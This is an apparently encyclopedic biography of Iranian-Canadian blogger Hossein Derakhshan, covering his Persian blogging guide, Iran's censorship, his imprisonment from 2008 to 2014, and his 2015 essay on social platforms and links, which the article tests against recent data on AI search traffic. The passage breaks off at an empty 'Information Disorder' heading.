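# Hossein Derakhshan: Persian blogging pioneer, Iranian prisoner and media researcher

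## Technology journalism in Tehran and the start of Persian blogging

Hossein Derakhshan, born in Tehran in 1975, is an Iranian-Canadian journalist and media researcher who helped start Persian-language blogging from Toronto in 2001. He writes online as Hoder, a name made from the first letters of his first and last names. Iran imprisoned him from 2008 to 2014, and since his release he has worked on disinformation, digital platforms and personalised media.

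### The reformist press

Derakhshan began his career at the newspapers that sprang up after Mohammad Khatami won the Iranian presidency in 1997. Khatami was a Reformist, part of the political camp that seeks to change the Islamic Republic from within. The new papers covered official corruption and the conduct of the ruling clergy, which the press had previously left alone. But Khatami did not control the courts. *Attacks on the Press in 1998*, by the New York-based Committee to Protect Journalists, describes how the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, used his hold over the judiciary to harass or close outspoken newspapers.

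Editors reopened closed newspapers under new names. A court shut the daily *Jameah* in July 1998, and its successor, *Tous*, lasted until September. The same management's next paper, *Neshat*, closed a year later over two articles against capital punishment, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 1999*. *Asr-e Azadegan* followed on 7 October 1999, according to Wikipedia. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that conservatives called these titles "serial newspapers", while reformists called the people who kept suing them "serial plaintiffs".

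Derakhshan wrote a daily column called "Internet" for *Asr-e Azadegan*. It used plain language, and by his account readers' emails filled his inbox every day. Taylor, in *A Dissident's Diary*, a profile for the University of Toronto's magazine, dates the column to Khatami's first months in office, but the paper did not exist until two years later. According to Taylor, a friend of Derakhshan's brother had shown him in 1995 how to use a modem to join a Persian-language network of about thirty people, and its moderators eventually suspended him after he asked how much power the Supreme Leader should have. Taylor adds that Iran then had fewer than 200,000 internet users.

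On 20 April 2000 Khamenei told a congregation of 100,000 in Tehran that ten to fifteen papers were writing as if "directed from one center" (Committee to Protect Journalists, *Iran Briefing*, 2000). Within four days the judiciary had closed fourteen papers, though it soon let one reopen. By the end of the year the number was about thirty (Committee to Protect Journalists, *Attacks on the Press 2000*, 2001). Derakhshan (2003), in *The real Iran*, remembered the judiciary closing "all reformist papers in one night". His account is somewhat simplified, since he moved to another Reformist daily, *Hayat-e No*, which survived until January 2003. His column there, "A Window to the Life", was named after Hitchcock's *Rear Window* and grew into a weekly page on digital culture and computer games. He emigrated to Toronto in December 2000.

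The closures continued after he left. Samii (2003), in *The Iranian Media in 2003*, counted roughly 100 in three and a half years and linked them to the internet's growing importance as a news source. A writer without a newspaper could publish on the web with no press and very little money, and the authorities did not at first regulate it systematically. Derakhshan told Mayer (2004), in the interview *Hossein Derakhshan on how the internet has changed Iran*, that readers could get online anonymously with prepaid cards that cost about ten dollars for ten hours.

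In Toronto, where he had a fast internet connection for the first time, Derakhshan came across Blogger, a free service for publishing weblogs, or blogs, which are sites of dated entries with the newest at the top. On 25 September 2001 he began his own in Persian. He called it *Sardabir: khodam*, "Editor: Myself", because he could now publish directly to his readers. He first maintained the pages by hand and later moved them to Blogger. Dozens of readers of his old column found him again, and many asked how to start their own blogs.

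### Why Persian was hard to publish

Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding is the table that pairs those numbers with characters. ASCII, the table that most free blog hosts assumed, has 128 places, enough for English letters, digits and punctuation, but it includes no Persian letters. Later tables doubled the space, and each region filled the new half with its own letters. The Persian versions of Windows that appeared in Iran in the 1990s each had a separate encoding, according to the timeline kept by Persian Computing. The same stored number could therefore stand for different characters on different machines. For example, 211 is the letter س, an "s", in Windows-1256, Microsoft's table for Arabic script, but Ó in the Western European table.

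Unicode, the standard that gives every letter of every script its own number, removes the ambiguity. The number of س is U+0633. Web pages usually store these numbers as bytes using UTF-8, which needs two bytes for this letter. In binary, 0633 is 11000110011. UTF-8 puts the marker 110 before the first five digits and the marker 10 before the last six, which gives 11011000 and 10110011, or D8 and B3. A browser using UTF-8 joins the two bytes and displays س. A browser set to Western European encoding reads them as two separate characters and displays "Ø³", so the four letters of سلام, "hello", become eight characters. The file is undamaged, and a line in the page's header that names the right encoding fixes the problem.

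Text direction was another difficulty, because Persian runs from right to left but numerals and foreign words within it run from left to right, and software has to handle both. Late in 2000 Saeed Darya, who had helped to develop a site for Arabic and Persian, wrote in the mailing-list thread *Re: Arabic UNicode in XML* that only Internet Explorer 5 and later versions displayed the right-to-left portion properly. A correspondent who looked at the site replied that its Arabic-script text seemed to be a series of small images. Iran also had no national standard for Persian in Unicode. According to FarsiWeb Project's *Persian Information Interchange Standard*, a group working with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran presented the first draft on 12 September 2001, and the standards committee approved the text the following spring.

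Blogger did not support Unicode in 2001, and its page designs assumed text that starts on the left. People could still publish in Persian, because software without Unicode support will often store unfamiliar bytes and return them unchanged. The writer then had to make sure that the reader's browser interpreted those bytes correctly. Support for right-to-left text came much later, when Blogger (2008) announced rearranged templates for Persian, Arabic and Hebrew, with buttons that set the direction of each paragraph.

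### The guide of November 2001

Derakhshan published his instructions, "How to make a blog in Persian", on 5 November 2001. He later gave the date as 25 September, the day his blog began, and Esmaili, in *Hoder's Virtual Struggle for Freedom*, dates both the blog and the guide to 2002. The November date is better supported. It matches a timeline in Nieman Reports, Harvard's journalism magazine, and fits the early growth figures.

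The guide explained step by step, in Persian, how to open a free Blogger account and publish on it in Unicode. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Weblogs* describes it as a simple tutorial for using existing English-language hosts. Sinosplice's *Unicode with Blogger*, written for Chinese bloggers two years later, in 2003, gives an idea of the work involved. Users chose UTF-8 from a menu in Blogger's formatting settings, saved the change, and then added a line to the head section of the template, the file that controls the look of every page. Derakhshan's first readers had no such menu, and presumably had to rely on the template and their own browser settings.

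Some journalists credited him with more than a tutorial. Delio (2003), in *Blogs Opening Iranian Society?*, wrote that he "ported some basic blogging tools from ASCII to Unicode". The Christian Science Monitor's *Proliferating Iranian weblogs give voice to taboo topics* credited him with a protocol that all of Iran's bloggers used. Mohamed Abdel Dayem of the Committee to Protect Journalists, in Nieman Reports' *Iran*, mentioned a guide and software. Derakhshan himself mentions only the guide, which is more plausible because Unicode already contained the letters and Blogger already did the publishing. People lacked an explanation that a newspaper reader could follow. Wired News, which published Delio's report, also attached a warning that it could not confirm some sources in a number of Delio's stories.

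### How fast blogging grew, and why

Derakhshan hoped that the guide would bring the number of Iranian blogs to 100 within a year. By the end of 2001, less than two months later, there were more than 200, according to *The Politics of/in Blogging in Iran* (Khiabany and Sreberny, 2007). Later estimates diverged. The best-known figure, 64,000, comes from a 2004 census of the world's blogs by an American body, the National Institute for Technology in Liberal Education (NITLE). The Tyee (2005) gave the same figure when it introduced an extract from Nasrin Alavi's book on Persian blogs.

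| Date | Number of blogs | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2001 | More than 200 | Khiabany and Sreberny |
| May 2003 | About 12,000 | Derakhshan, speaking in Vienna, in Delio |
| May 2003 | 50,000 active | The blogger Pedram Moallemian, in Khiabany and Sreberny |
| June 2003 | 20,000 bloggers | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 2004 | 64,000 | NITLE census |
| October 2005 | 700,000 in all, of which 40,000 to 110,000 active | The Blog Herald, in Khiabany and Sreberny |
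| 2006 | Over 100,000 | Esmaili |
| 2009 | About 60,000 regularly updated | Harvard's Berkman Center, in Nieman Reports |

The two figures for May 2003 differ by a factor of four, partly because some people counted every blog ever opened and others counted only those still in use. The 2005 estimate classed between 6 and 16 per cent of the total as active, so the increase from 64,000 to 700,000 probably does not reflect tenfold growth in a year. In December 2005 Derakhshan put the total above 700,000, excluding blogs on foreign hosts such as Google's, according to Global Voices' *Iran* (2005), a post on an international bloggers' site to which he contributed. Khiabany and Sreberny also point out that a count by language includes Afghans and Tajiks who write in Persian but excludes Iranians who write in English, and that some blogs have several authors. They still find even the most conservative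 estimates impressive.

Derakhshan's guide explains the growth of Persian blogging in its first months much better than in later years. In late 2001 he had a working method and readers who had asked for it, and the number of blogs passed his target almost immediately. In June 2002, however, a company in Iran launched PersianBlog, a free host in Persian, and other hosts followed. Its users did not need a workaround for an English-language service. Khiabany and Sreberny reproduce a count that gives PersianBlog 20,440 blogs, second in the world to Google's Blogspot with 60,642. Poynter's *Blogging Takes Off in Iran* summarised an Associated Press report that credited the boom to a Persian-language blogging service and named Derakhshan only as the author of a popular blog.

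Derakhshan attributed the growth of Persian blogging mainly to newspaper closures. He said in Vienna in 2003 that people had turned to the internet for news because the authorities had shut about ninety newspapers, and that weblogs would flourish until Iran had a free press again. Khiabany and Sreberny doubt that repression or cheap software is enough to cause such a boom, since both existed in countries such as Egypt and Turkey without a comparable one. They explain it by a combination of a state divided into factions, private companies that wanted a share of the media market, and above all a dissatisfied young population. Derakhshan's early blogging guide and his following as a columnist might also have helped set Iran apart, but Khiabany and Sreberny do not test that.

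Derakhshan kept recruiting bloggers after the guide. During the student protests of June 2003, he urged students to blog what they saw, in Persian or English, and listed the blogs that carried first-hand reports in a surviving post, hoder (2003), in *Webblogs*. Iranian security officials seem to have considered him highly influential. A blogger friend who fled to the Netherlands after about twenty days in custody told him that interrogators had asked about Derakhshan's role in promoting weblogs and who was supporting him.

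### The title "father of Persian blogging"

Derakhshan was not the first to blog in Persian. Salman Jariri published a post explaining what a blog is on 7 September 2001, and Iranian bloggers celebrate that date as their anniversary (Global Voices, 2006). Derakhshan's "Editor: Myself" began eighteen days later. Khiabany and Sreberny also name Jariri first but put Derakhshan two months behind him, and may be confusing the start of his blog with the guide. *Battle of the blogs* (Amini, 2008) credits a student called "Salman Jarbar", evidently the same person. Alavi, more cautious than many reporters, called Derakhshan's blog "one of the very first". Jariri therefore had a Persian blog online before the guide existed.

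Abdel Dayem explained the nickname "blogfather" as homage from Persian-language bloggers to Derakhshan, whose guide let them write in their own script instead of spelling Persian in Latin letters. He earned it in that sense, at least for the first wave. Global Voices went further, writing in his author biography that the guide "should take much of the credit" for inspiring thousands of blogs. The early numbers support that claim, but not for the tens of thousands of blogs that came after PersianBlog.

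Bloggers called the Persian blogosphere Weblogistan, "land of the weblogs". Its sites were connected by hyperlinks, which Derakhshan would defend in a later essay. Western reporters tended to describe its bloggers as young, secular and opposed to the state. Encyclopaedia Iranica cites several scholars who object that this description leaves out the religious conservatives and government officials who also blogged. Parsiblog, a host founded in 2005 to encourage religious blogs, soon had about 4,000 of them.

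### Podcasts and filtering

Derakhshan also promoted podcasting to Iranians. Audio was closer than text to broadcasting, which Iran's constitution reserves for the state. When Parsiblog announced its own podcasting service, the state broadcaster pressured the company, which suspended the plan.

By then the authorities were also filtering text by ordering internet providers to block websites. Derakhshan described the method in openDemocracy's *Censor this*. From the summer of 2003 the government sent providers secret blacklists and told them to block the sites' numerical addresses. Because many sites can share one address, the orders also cut off unlisted pages and, for a time, all of Blogspot and PersianBlog. Providers that feared closure blocked more than the list required, while others with political protectors ignored it and gained customers. Because blocking varied by provider, users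 disagreed in good faith about whether censorship existed.

In December 2003 Derakhshan founded "Stop censoring us", a blog that tracked Iran's blocking of websites. *Summary of Iran Stories in Today's Broadcasts* (Nateghi, 2003) reports that President Khatami told reporters that month, at a United Nations summit in Geneva, that Iran blocked only 240 "immoral and pornographic" sites. Hundreds of Iranians had already reported blocked news sites and political blogs to a blog covering the summit. One of Khatami's deputies then wrote on his own blog that the president had not lied but had lacked information. The deputy added that he had sent Khatami a list.

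"Stop censoring us" later obtained and published a blacklist, which outsiders could then test. The OpenNet Initiative, a research partnership of the universities of Toronto, Harvard and Cambridge, tried to open every page on it through ten computers in Iran, with a control in Toronto. *Internet Content Filtering in Iran* (2004) reports that 378 of the 546 pages, or 69 per cent, failed to load in most tests. The rate was over 80 per cent in both the sexual category and the political, religious or social category, which contradicts the claim that Iran filtered only pornography. The rate for blogs was 34 per cent, and the researchers thought that officials might have eased the blocking of blogs after CNN reported on it in July 2003. They cautioned that all ten computers used the same state-owned provider, so the results could not show what customers of other companies saw.

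Iran's internet filters began blocking Derakhshan's own blog in 2004. That year he told Mayer that blocking had become much heavier since May and that almost every popular site had lost nearly half its users. In January 2005 the government ordered providers to filter several of the largest Persian blog hosts. Readers in Iran still could not open his site in 2009, when Abdel Dayem wrote about him.

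## Political writing, arrest and six years in prison

### The 2005 visit and the signed apology

In June 2005 Derakhshan returned to Tehran to watch Iran's presidential election. He was still a Reformist. He told Taylor that he wanted elected politicians to make the real decisions and the Supreme Leader to become a ceremonial figure, and that he had thought of using weblogs to win a seat on Tehran's city council. He met the Reformist candidate Mostafa Moin, whose aides thought Derakhshan could help them reach younger voters. Moin lost, and the hardliner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president.

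On 10 June, Derakhshan posted advice for his readers in case Iran arrested him. They should "spread the word", involve the English-language media, get the coverage into Persian and keep it going. When he tried to leave Iran, officials stopped him, detained him briefly and summoned him to the Ministry of Intelligence. A few days later, an intelligence official questioned him about his blog's content and made him sign an apology before letting him go. Once abroad, he published an account of this on his website.

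### Two visits to Israel

Derakhshan went to Israel in early 2006 and early 2007, both times on his Canadian passport. Before the first trip he wrote that, as a citizen journalist, he wanted to show his "20,000 daily Iranian readers what Israel really looks like", words that PEN America's *Serious Concern for Detained Iranian-Canadian Journalist Hossein Derakhshan* later quoted in his defence. As a peace activist, he wanted to tell Israelis that most Iranians did not identify with Ahmadinejad's rhetoric, and that an attack would hurt the young people who were gradually reforming the system. On the second trip he spoke at a conference at Ben-Gurion University about whether weblogs were helping democracy in Iran.

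He made both visits openly. He announced the first on his blog, and Haaretz, the Jerusalem Post and the BBC covered his contacts with Israelis. He wrote beforehand that the trip might keep him out of Iran "for a long time", and added that as a Canadian he had the right to visit any country. But Iran forbids its citizens to travel to Israel and does not recognise dual nationality, so his Canadian passport was unlikely to help him in an Iranian court.

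### From critic to defender of the Islamic Republic

In August 2006, on a Washington Post opinion site, Derakhshan supported an Iranian nuclear weapon as a deterrent to invasion, on the condition that Iran first normalise its relations with the United States and Israel. Later summaries tend to omit this condition. For example, The World's *After six years in prison, an Iranian blogger sees a very different Internet* (2016) describes him simply as an advocate of Iran's nuclear weapons programme.

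That December, in a post called "Between Khamenei and Bush", he wrote that if the United States attacked Iran he would "go back and fight these bastards", despite all his problems with the Islamic Republic. He said he could not sit and watch the Americans "make a Baghdad out of Tehran". In February 2007 he expanded the post into an article for the Guardian, "Stop Bullying Iran". He still says he was defending Iran against the fate of Iraq, which the United States had invaded in 2003, but he has given up the nuclear argument. *Iran's Weapon of Mass Disruption*, his essay from the third week of the US-Israeli war on Iran, calls the nuclear programme futile and denies it ever produced deterrence.

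His support for Ahmadinejad is harder to date. The journalist Omid Memarian, in *Iranian Blogger Sentenced to Justify Regime's Coup Plot Claims* for the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, dates it to 2005, when Ahmadinejad came to power. That seems too early, given what Derakhshan planned to tell Israelis in 2006. Hamid Tehrani of Global Voices dated it to more than a year before Derakhshan's return to Iran in October 2008, which fits Derakhshan's writing better. In a post on 6 October 2008, quoted in the Committee to Protect Journalists' notice *Iranian blogger detained* (2009), Derakhshan praised "Ahmadinejad's brilliant strategy" of dismissing Israel while smiling at the United States.

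He also turned against other Iranians abroad. The cartoonist Nikahang Kowsar said in *Iran's "Blogfather" Gets 20-Year Prison Sentence* (Memarian, 2010) that Derakhshan had called critics of the government "agents of neo-liberalism" or "enemies of Iran". Kowsar still thought the charges against Derakhshan were baseless and said he was entitled to speak his mind.

One such quarrel, with Mehdi Khalaji, a fellow at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, led to a lawsuit. In a Persian post, Derakhshan accused Khalaji of serving the "enemies of his people and humanity", by which he meant the hawkish American policymakers on the think tank's board. In August 2007, Derakhshan's web host, the Florida company Hosting Matters, closed his account, allegedly because Khalaji had intimidated the company. Khalaji considered the post defamatory and sued for $2 million that November. The case ended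 without a judgment on the libel claim after Iran imprisoned Derakhshan.

### Why he went back in 2008

Derakhshan finished a master's degree at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London in 2008 and announced in his first tweet that he was moving back to Tehran. His friend Sandrine Murcia wrote in *Hossein Derakhshan may face death penalty* (2010) that he was returning because he missed his family and the city, did not want to lose touch with life in Iran, and hoped to be there for the thirtieth anniversary of the revolution and the next presidential election. He planned to stay for about a year.

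His mother, Ozra Kiarashpour, told the website Kamtarin that he had discussed a job in Tehran with Press TV, the state's English-language channel. She said he had also cleared the trip with the High Council of Iranian Affairs Abroad, a government body that deals with expatriates, and that it had promised him a visit without problems. IWPR identified the council's head as Esfandiar Rahim Mashai, a close ally of Ahmadinejad. An unnamed source close to Derakhshan also told Memarian that a senior official had approved the trip, and that Derakhshan believed his support for the president would protect him. Friends had warned him against going.

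Accounts differ on how much danger he expected. According to Murcia, he knew the police would question and probably arrest him, but thought he would at least get to explain his writings in public. His mother said he expected to be questioned but not arrested. The evidence for the promise of safety is her word and one anonymous source, both reported by Memarian. The council has not publicly confirmed it. If the promise was real, it came from the president's side of the government, and by most accounts a different part of the state arrested him.

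### The arrest and the first accusations

Derakhshan reached Tehran on 17 October 2008, using a travel document from Iran's embassy in Paris. In an appeal that December, Amnesty International reported that six plain-clothes officials with a search warrant arrested him at his family's home on 1 November and took his computer. In a later appeal, it put the number of officials at five. The Committee to Protect Journalists considers the exact date of the arrest unknown, and the group Human Rights Activists in Iran gives it as 2 November in a report.

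It is also unclear who sent the officials. The International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran's *Controversial Blogger's Detention Confirmed* (2008) attributes the raid to the office of Tehran's prosecutor, Saeed Mortazavi. IWPR blames the intelligence arm of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to the Supreme Leader. Derakhshan also names the Guards in a statement on his website.

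Jahan News, a website close to Iranian intelligence, broke the news on 17 November and reported that he had confessed to spying for Israel. Global Voices warned within days that Jahan was not a reliable source and that serious agencies did not quote it. Derakhshan's family received four phone calls from him, each about a minute long, but heard nothing after late November.

On 30 December the judiciary confirmed that it was holding him. Its spokesman, Alireza Jamshidi, told reporters that a Revolutionary Court, which handles national security cases, was investigating Derakhshan, and that the accusations included what he had written about the "Pure Imams", the early leaders whom Shia Muslims revere. Global Voices called them "key figures of the Shiite faith", while CPJ referred to a single "key cleric", possibly a translation error. Jamshidi did not mention Israel. *Iranian-Canadian blogger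 has been detained, judiciary confirms* (2008), a Reuters report carried by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, cites the judiciary only for the custody and the investigation, and attributes the spying charge, which no official had publicly confirmed, to Canadian media.

### Solitary confinement and the confession

Derakhshan says the Guards kept him in solitary confinement for eight consecutive months, without books or newspapers. He later described his confinement in the magazine Tank. After five months, guards moved him to a larger cell in the Guards' section of Evin, perhaps three metres by three, where he could walk in a figure of eight. The International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran's *Release Iranian-Canadian Blogger after One Year of Arbitrary Detention* (2009) gives nearly ten months. Eight fits the other evidence better, because officials told the family in July 2009 that he was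 out of solitary. Mass arrests after the disputed election that June had left Evin short of cells, and the prison put some of the new detainees in with him.

Human Rights Activists in Iran published the most detailed report of ill-treatment in October 2009, which Hayes reproduced in *Iran's hidden prisoners* for openDemocracy. According to the report, interrogators beat Derakhshan repeatedly, made him do squats in cold showers and threatened to arrest his father and sister unless he confessed to espionage. Later that month, his parents had dinner with him in Evin. Boing Boing (2009) relayed that his brother Hamed had told the journalist Cyrus Farivar that Derakhshan confirmed the beatings and squats. The public therefore heard his account second-hand, through his family, who had until then avoided publicity and still hoped for leniency.

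Derakhshan withdrew his confessions. Human Rights Activists in Iran reported that he told a judge in September 2009 that he had made them all under pressure. Its report also says that he agreed under pressure to record a televised confession, but that his captors abandoned the recording session. A source told IWPR, however, that he had refused to give one.

The authorities may have used the confession for political purposes. After the election, Tehran's deputy prosecutor told a court that foreigners had planned the protests as a "velvet coup", and cited a confession by an unnamed spy who had come home to play a role in the vote. IWPR was certain that the spy was Derakhshan. The indictment named organisations he had worked for or had contact with, including Global Voices and the Dutch charity Hivos. IWPR concluded that the Guards had been preparing a case against the Reformists months before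 the protests. The identification is plausible, but the prosecutor withheld the spy's name, and much of the rest of this account relies on anonymous sources.

### Trial and sentence

The trial opened on 23 June 2010 before Judge Abolqasem Salavati, who had presided over major trials of opposition figures the year before. By then, Derakhshan had been detained without charge for about nineteen months. The semi-official agency Fars reported that a prosecutor read out the charges in front of his lawyer and family, but his sister wrote on the family's blog that the court had kept her parents out, according to Golnaz Esfandiari of RFE/RL. She also complained that some media were republishing old writings for which he had already apologised. The family still did not expect a long sentence, but in September reports spread that the prosecution wanted the death penalty.

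On 28 September 2010, Branch 15 of the Revolutionary Court sentenced Derakhshan to nineteen and a half years in prison. The International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran's *Iranian Blogger Hossein Derakhshan Sentenced to Over 19 Years in Prison* cites the conservative website Mashregh for the terms, which also included a five-year ban from political parties and the media and repayment of €30,750, $2,900 and £200 that he had allegedly received. Mashregh did not explain where the money came from or what it was for. His family and his lawyer, Mohammad Ali Mahdavi, learned of the verdict from the website.

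Outsiders therefore know about the judgment mainly from Mashregh, which The Hindu described as close to the presidential office, and from Fars and Jahan. These outlets listed five charges but did not publish the court's reasoning. The table pairs each charge with the conduct it seems to be based on.

| Reported charge | Probable conduct | Basis for the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation with hostile states | The visits to Israel, perhaps also the foreign money | The Hindu read the charge as a reference to Israel. The link to the money is inferred |
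| Propaganda against the system | Posts critical of Khamenei, Ahmadinejad and the cleric Mesbah Yazdi | Inferred from posts that Jahan quoted when the trial opened |
| Propaganda for counter-revolutionary groups | Posts in support of Reformists | Inferred from the same Jahan report |
| Insulting religious sanctities | Posts about the Shia imams and other religious figures | The judiciary's spokesman mentioned such writing in December 2008 |
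| Setting up and managing obscene websites | Probably his own blog, which broke taboos about sex and alcohol | Inferred. The reports do not name the websites |

Derakhshan's lawyer said that much of the evidence consisted of blog posts, according to Amnesty International's October 2010 appeal. In Nieman Storyboard's *5(ish) Questions*, Derakhshan attributed the charges mostly to posts from 2001 to 2008. Much of the case therefore concerned writing from before he changed sides. Tehrani noticed that Jahan had left out Derakhshan's support for Ahmadinejad, and thought that its supposed "insults" were merely opinions and criticism.

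The length of the sentence suggests that the Israel visits mattered too. According to Amnesty International's summaries of the penal code, propaganda against the state carries at most a year in prison, and insulting religion carries up to five years when it is not a capital offence. If the court applied those limits and added the terms together, the two propaganda charges and the insult charge would account for at most seven years, and the hostile-states and obscene-websites charges for at least twelve and a half. This calculation is rough because the reports give no breakdown.

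During the trial, a spokesman for Reporters Without Borders told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that the true nature of the charges was unclear and that Derakhshan's writing over the previous two years had posed no danger to the government. IWPR, citing a source close to the family, attributed the case to senior Guards' belief that his conversion was a ruse.

### The campaign for his release

Nineteen Iranian bloggers published a letter in December 2008 that "categorically" condemned the circumstances of Derakhshan's arrest and demanded his immediate release. The Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi called for his release the same month. Supporters set up a website, "Free the Blogfather", and a Facebook group.

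The campaign remained fairly small. Hayes blamed the lack of hard information and, probably, Derakhshan's support for Ahmadinejad and attacks on critics in the West. The family's silence must have contributed. In 2005 Derakhshan had advised making as much noise as possible, but his father, Hassan, a merchant with conservative connections, preferred to work within the system and turned foreign reporters away. Derakhshan's mother said he had left them no instructions this time.

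The family changed its approach in October 2009, having seen him only twice in a year, for a few minutes each time. Hassan Derakhshan wrote to the head of the judiciary that he was complaining because the state had suspended the law, not because it was applying it. He did not know which agency was holding his son. Hamed criticised Canada for doing too little. Iran had refused Derakhshan consular help because it did not treat him as a Canadian.

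International groups became more active from then on. Human Rights Watch (2009) said it was especially concerned about his condition. Two days after he was sentenced, free-expression organisations jointly called for his release (Article 19, *Free Expression Organisations to Iran*, 2010). Amnesty International believed Iran was probably holding him only for peacefully expressing his views and, if so, wanted him freed immediately and unconditionally.

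### Bail, appeal and pardon

On 9 December 2010 the authorities released Derakhshan for two days on $1.5 million bail. The court had not announced the release, so Index on Censorship (2010) relied on a report by Mashregh. He had further short leaves in later years, according to CPJ's *Hossein Derakhshan*, and his Facebook page showed new activity in May 2011. That June his family said that the appeal court had upheld his conviction. In October 2013 his sentence was reduced to seventeen years under a pardon Khamenei had granted for Eid al-Fitr, the festival at the end of Ramadan.

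Khamenei pardoned him fully in 2014, and he left Evin on 19 November, a little over six years after his arrest. In 2010, IWPR had cited a source close to the family as saying that the Supreme Leader had once sent an emissary to ask the Guards for a review and that they had refused. The pardon is consistent with that account but does not confirm it. Derakhshan wrote online that the pardon came just as he was returning to prison from leave. The Daily Beast's *Iran Frees Imprisoned Blogger* quotes his post, in which he thanked God, then Khamenei, then everyone who had supported and prayed for him.

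## The 2015 essay on the web, the disinformation report and the Harvard dispute

### The argument of "The Web We Have to Save"

Two weeks after leaving Evin, Derakhshan started a new Persian blog, *Ketabkhan* ("book-reader"), as part of an arts magazine that friends ran. He knew he now needed social networks to find readers, so he posted a link to one of his pieces on Facebook. The link appeared without a picture or description and got three likes. He told the story in *The Web We Have to Save*, an essay for the online magazine Matter in July 2015. Newspapers including Libération and Die Zeit published translations.

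Derakhshan recalls that in 2008 about 20,000 people a day visited his blog, even though Iran blocked it. They left relevant comments, other bloggers linked to his posts to argue with them, and any site he linked to got a sudden jump in visitors. He compares his return, and the hyperlink's loss of value, to a story in the Quran in which a man sleeps in a cave for 300 years, goes out to buy food and finds that his money is obsolete.

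Derakhshan's argument begins with the link, which sends some of one site's audience to another, and influence along with it. Anybody could link on the web of blogs, so no central editor decided who got read. He describes linking as a kind of gaze that brings a page to life. In his terms, a page without links to others is blind, and one that nobody looks at is dead, however many links it contains.

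Social networks treat a link as one more object, like a photo or a line of text. Users mostly post a single link and wait for likes, whereas a blogger would have put several in one paragraph. The networks also favour content uploaded to them directly. A photographer friend told Derakhshan that pictures he uploaded to Facebook collected many likes, which led Facebook to show them to more people, while pictures on his old blog started out less visible and stayed that way. Instagram restricted links the most. Users could type a web address beside a photo, but nobody could click on it. Derakhshan thought Twitter treated links somewhat better.

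Derakhshan mainly blames the stream, which he says was weakening links even before his arrest. Readers now open one app instead of a dozen sites to see what is new, and secret algorithms choose the posts they see for novelty, popularity and similarity to what they already like. The stream can leave out a brilliant paragraph by an unknown writer while giving a celebrity's ramblings instant attention. He accepts that a bad café should go out of business, but thinks opinions are different because unpopular ones survive, and become more radical when people cannot express them.

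Power therefore moves to companies and governments. When Derakhshan's host closed his account after his arrest because he could not pay, he still had a backup of his posts. Facebook users might save their posts but could lose their address on the site, and he imagined American companies closing Iranians' accounts because of sanctions. He also wrote that states which cooperate with Facebook and Twitter know more about their citizens than Iran knows about its own, because Iran controls the network but has no legal access to those companies. He worried even more about prediction than surveillance, writing that if Facebook needs only 300 likes to know people better than their spouses do, "predictability means control".

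Near the end of the essay, Derakhshan wonders whether he has been worrying about the wrong thing and the real loss is text itself. He sees a "books-internet" giving way to a "television-internet" that people watch passively. He developed this idea in an article shortly after the 2016 Brexit referendum. Drawing on the media critic Neil Postman, he argued that television rewards emotion over argument, that Facebook was adopting its format, and that demagogues such as Donald Trump would benefit.

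### How well the essay holds up

Other differences between 2008 and 2014 weaken the comparison. In 2008 Derakhshan had been blogging under a well-known name for seven years. In 2014 he had a new blog on somebody else's site after six years away, and he was promoting it on a network that Iran blocked. He might have got three likes even if Facebook had given links more prominence. There is also a large step from prediction to control. The figure of 300 likes comes from a 2015 experiment by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, who tested how well a computer could judge people's personalities against a questionnaire, which is a much narrower skill than controlling what people do.

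Manton Reece, a developer who was building a service for independent short blogs, agreed with Derakhshan about links but not about the stream. Reece considered the timeline a useful way to read and wanted independent sites to take it back from Twitter. They disagreed partly because they meant different things. Reece's timeline is a list of posts with the newest first, much like a blog, whereas Derakhshan objects mainly to a company choosing and ranking the posts. Reece's objection therefore weakens Derakhshan's comparison of every feed with television, but not his complaint about hidden ranking. Dave Winer, another developer, supported the complaint about links, pointing out that Facebook did not let users attach them to words within a post.

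Derakhshan wrote the essay in 2015, long before AI search. Google began showing AI Overviews, machine-written summaries above its ordinary results, to American users by default in May 2024, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Search that October. Derakhshan was criticizing social networks, and he still thought of search engines as businesses built on text and links. The newer evidence therefore tests his general argument that a service able to satisfy people on its own pages will send fewer of them elsewhere.

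The cleanest measurement of how AI search summaries affect traffic comes from Wikipedia. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet made the summaries standard. English traffic fell by about 5 per cent relative to both, or about 100 million visits a month. The effect on searches that displayed a summary was probably larger, because only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some queries.

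People rarely click from AI answers through to other sites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used a month of browsing data from 900 Americans, found clicks on a cited source in only about 1 per cent of visits to AI Overviews. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) followed American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside site, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google queries. The two figures are not quite comparable, because people also use ChatGPT for drafting and other tasks that need no website. They also found that, across all households, ChatGPT referred people to a wider range of sites than Google did, which does not fit Derakhshan's account.

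News sites have lost more traffic than Wikipedia. Google search sent 33 per cent less traffic to over 2,500 of them in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. TechCentral.ie (2026) cautioned that nobody knows how much of the decline is due to AI answers. Press Gazette reported that referrals from Facebook rose over the same year, so social networks do not always send fewer readers to other sites.

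The losses were heaviest among the kind of sites Derakhshan wanted to save. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported that search referrals over two years fell by 60 per cent for publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views and by 22 per cent for large ones. His 2008 blog, with 20,000 daily readers, would probably have counted as medium-sized, a group that lost 47 per cent. His claim that platforms keep readers from leaving has held up better than his claim that they always direct attention to what is already popular.

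### "Information Disorder"

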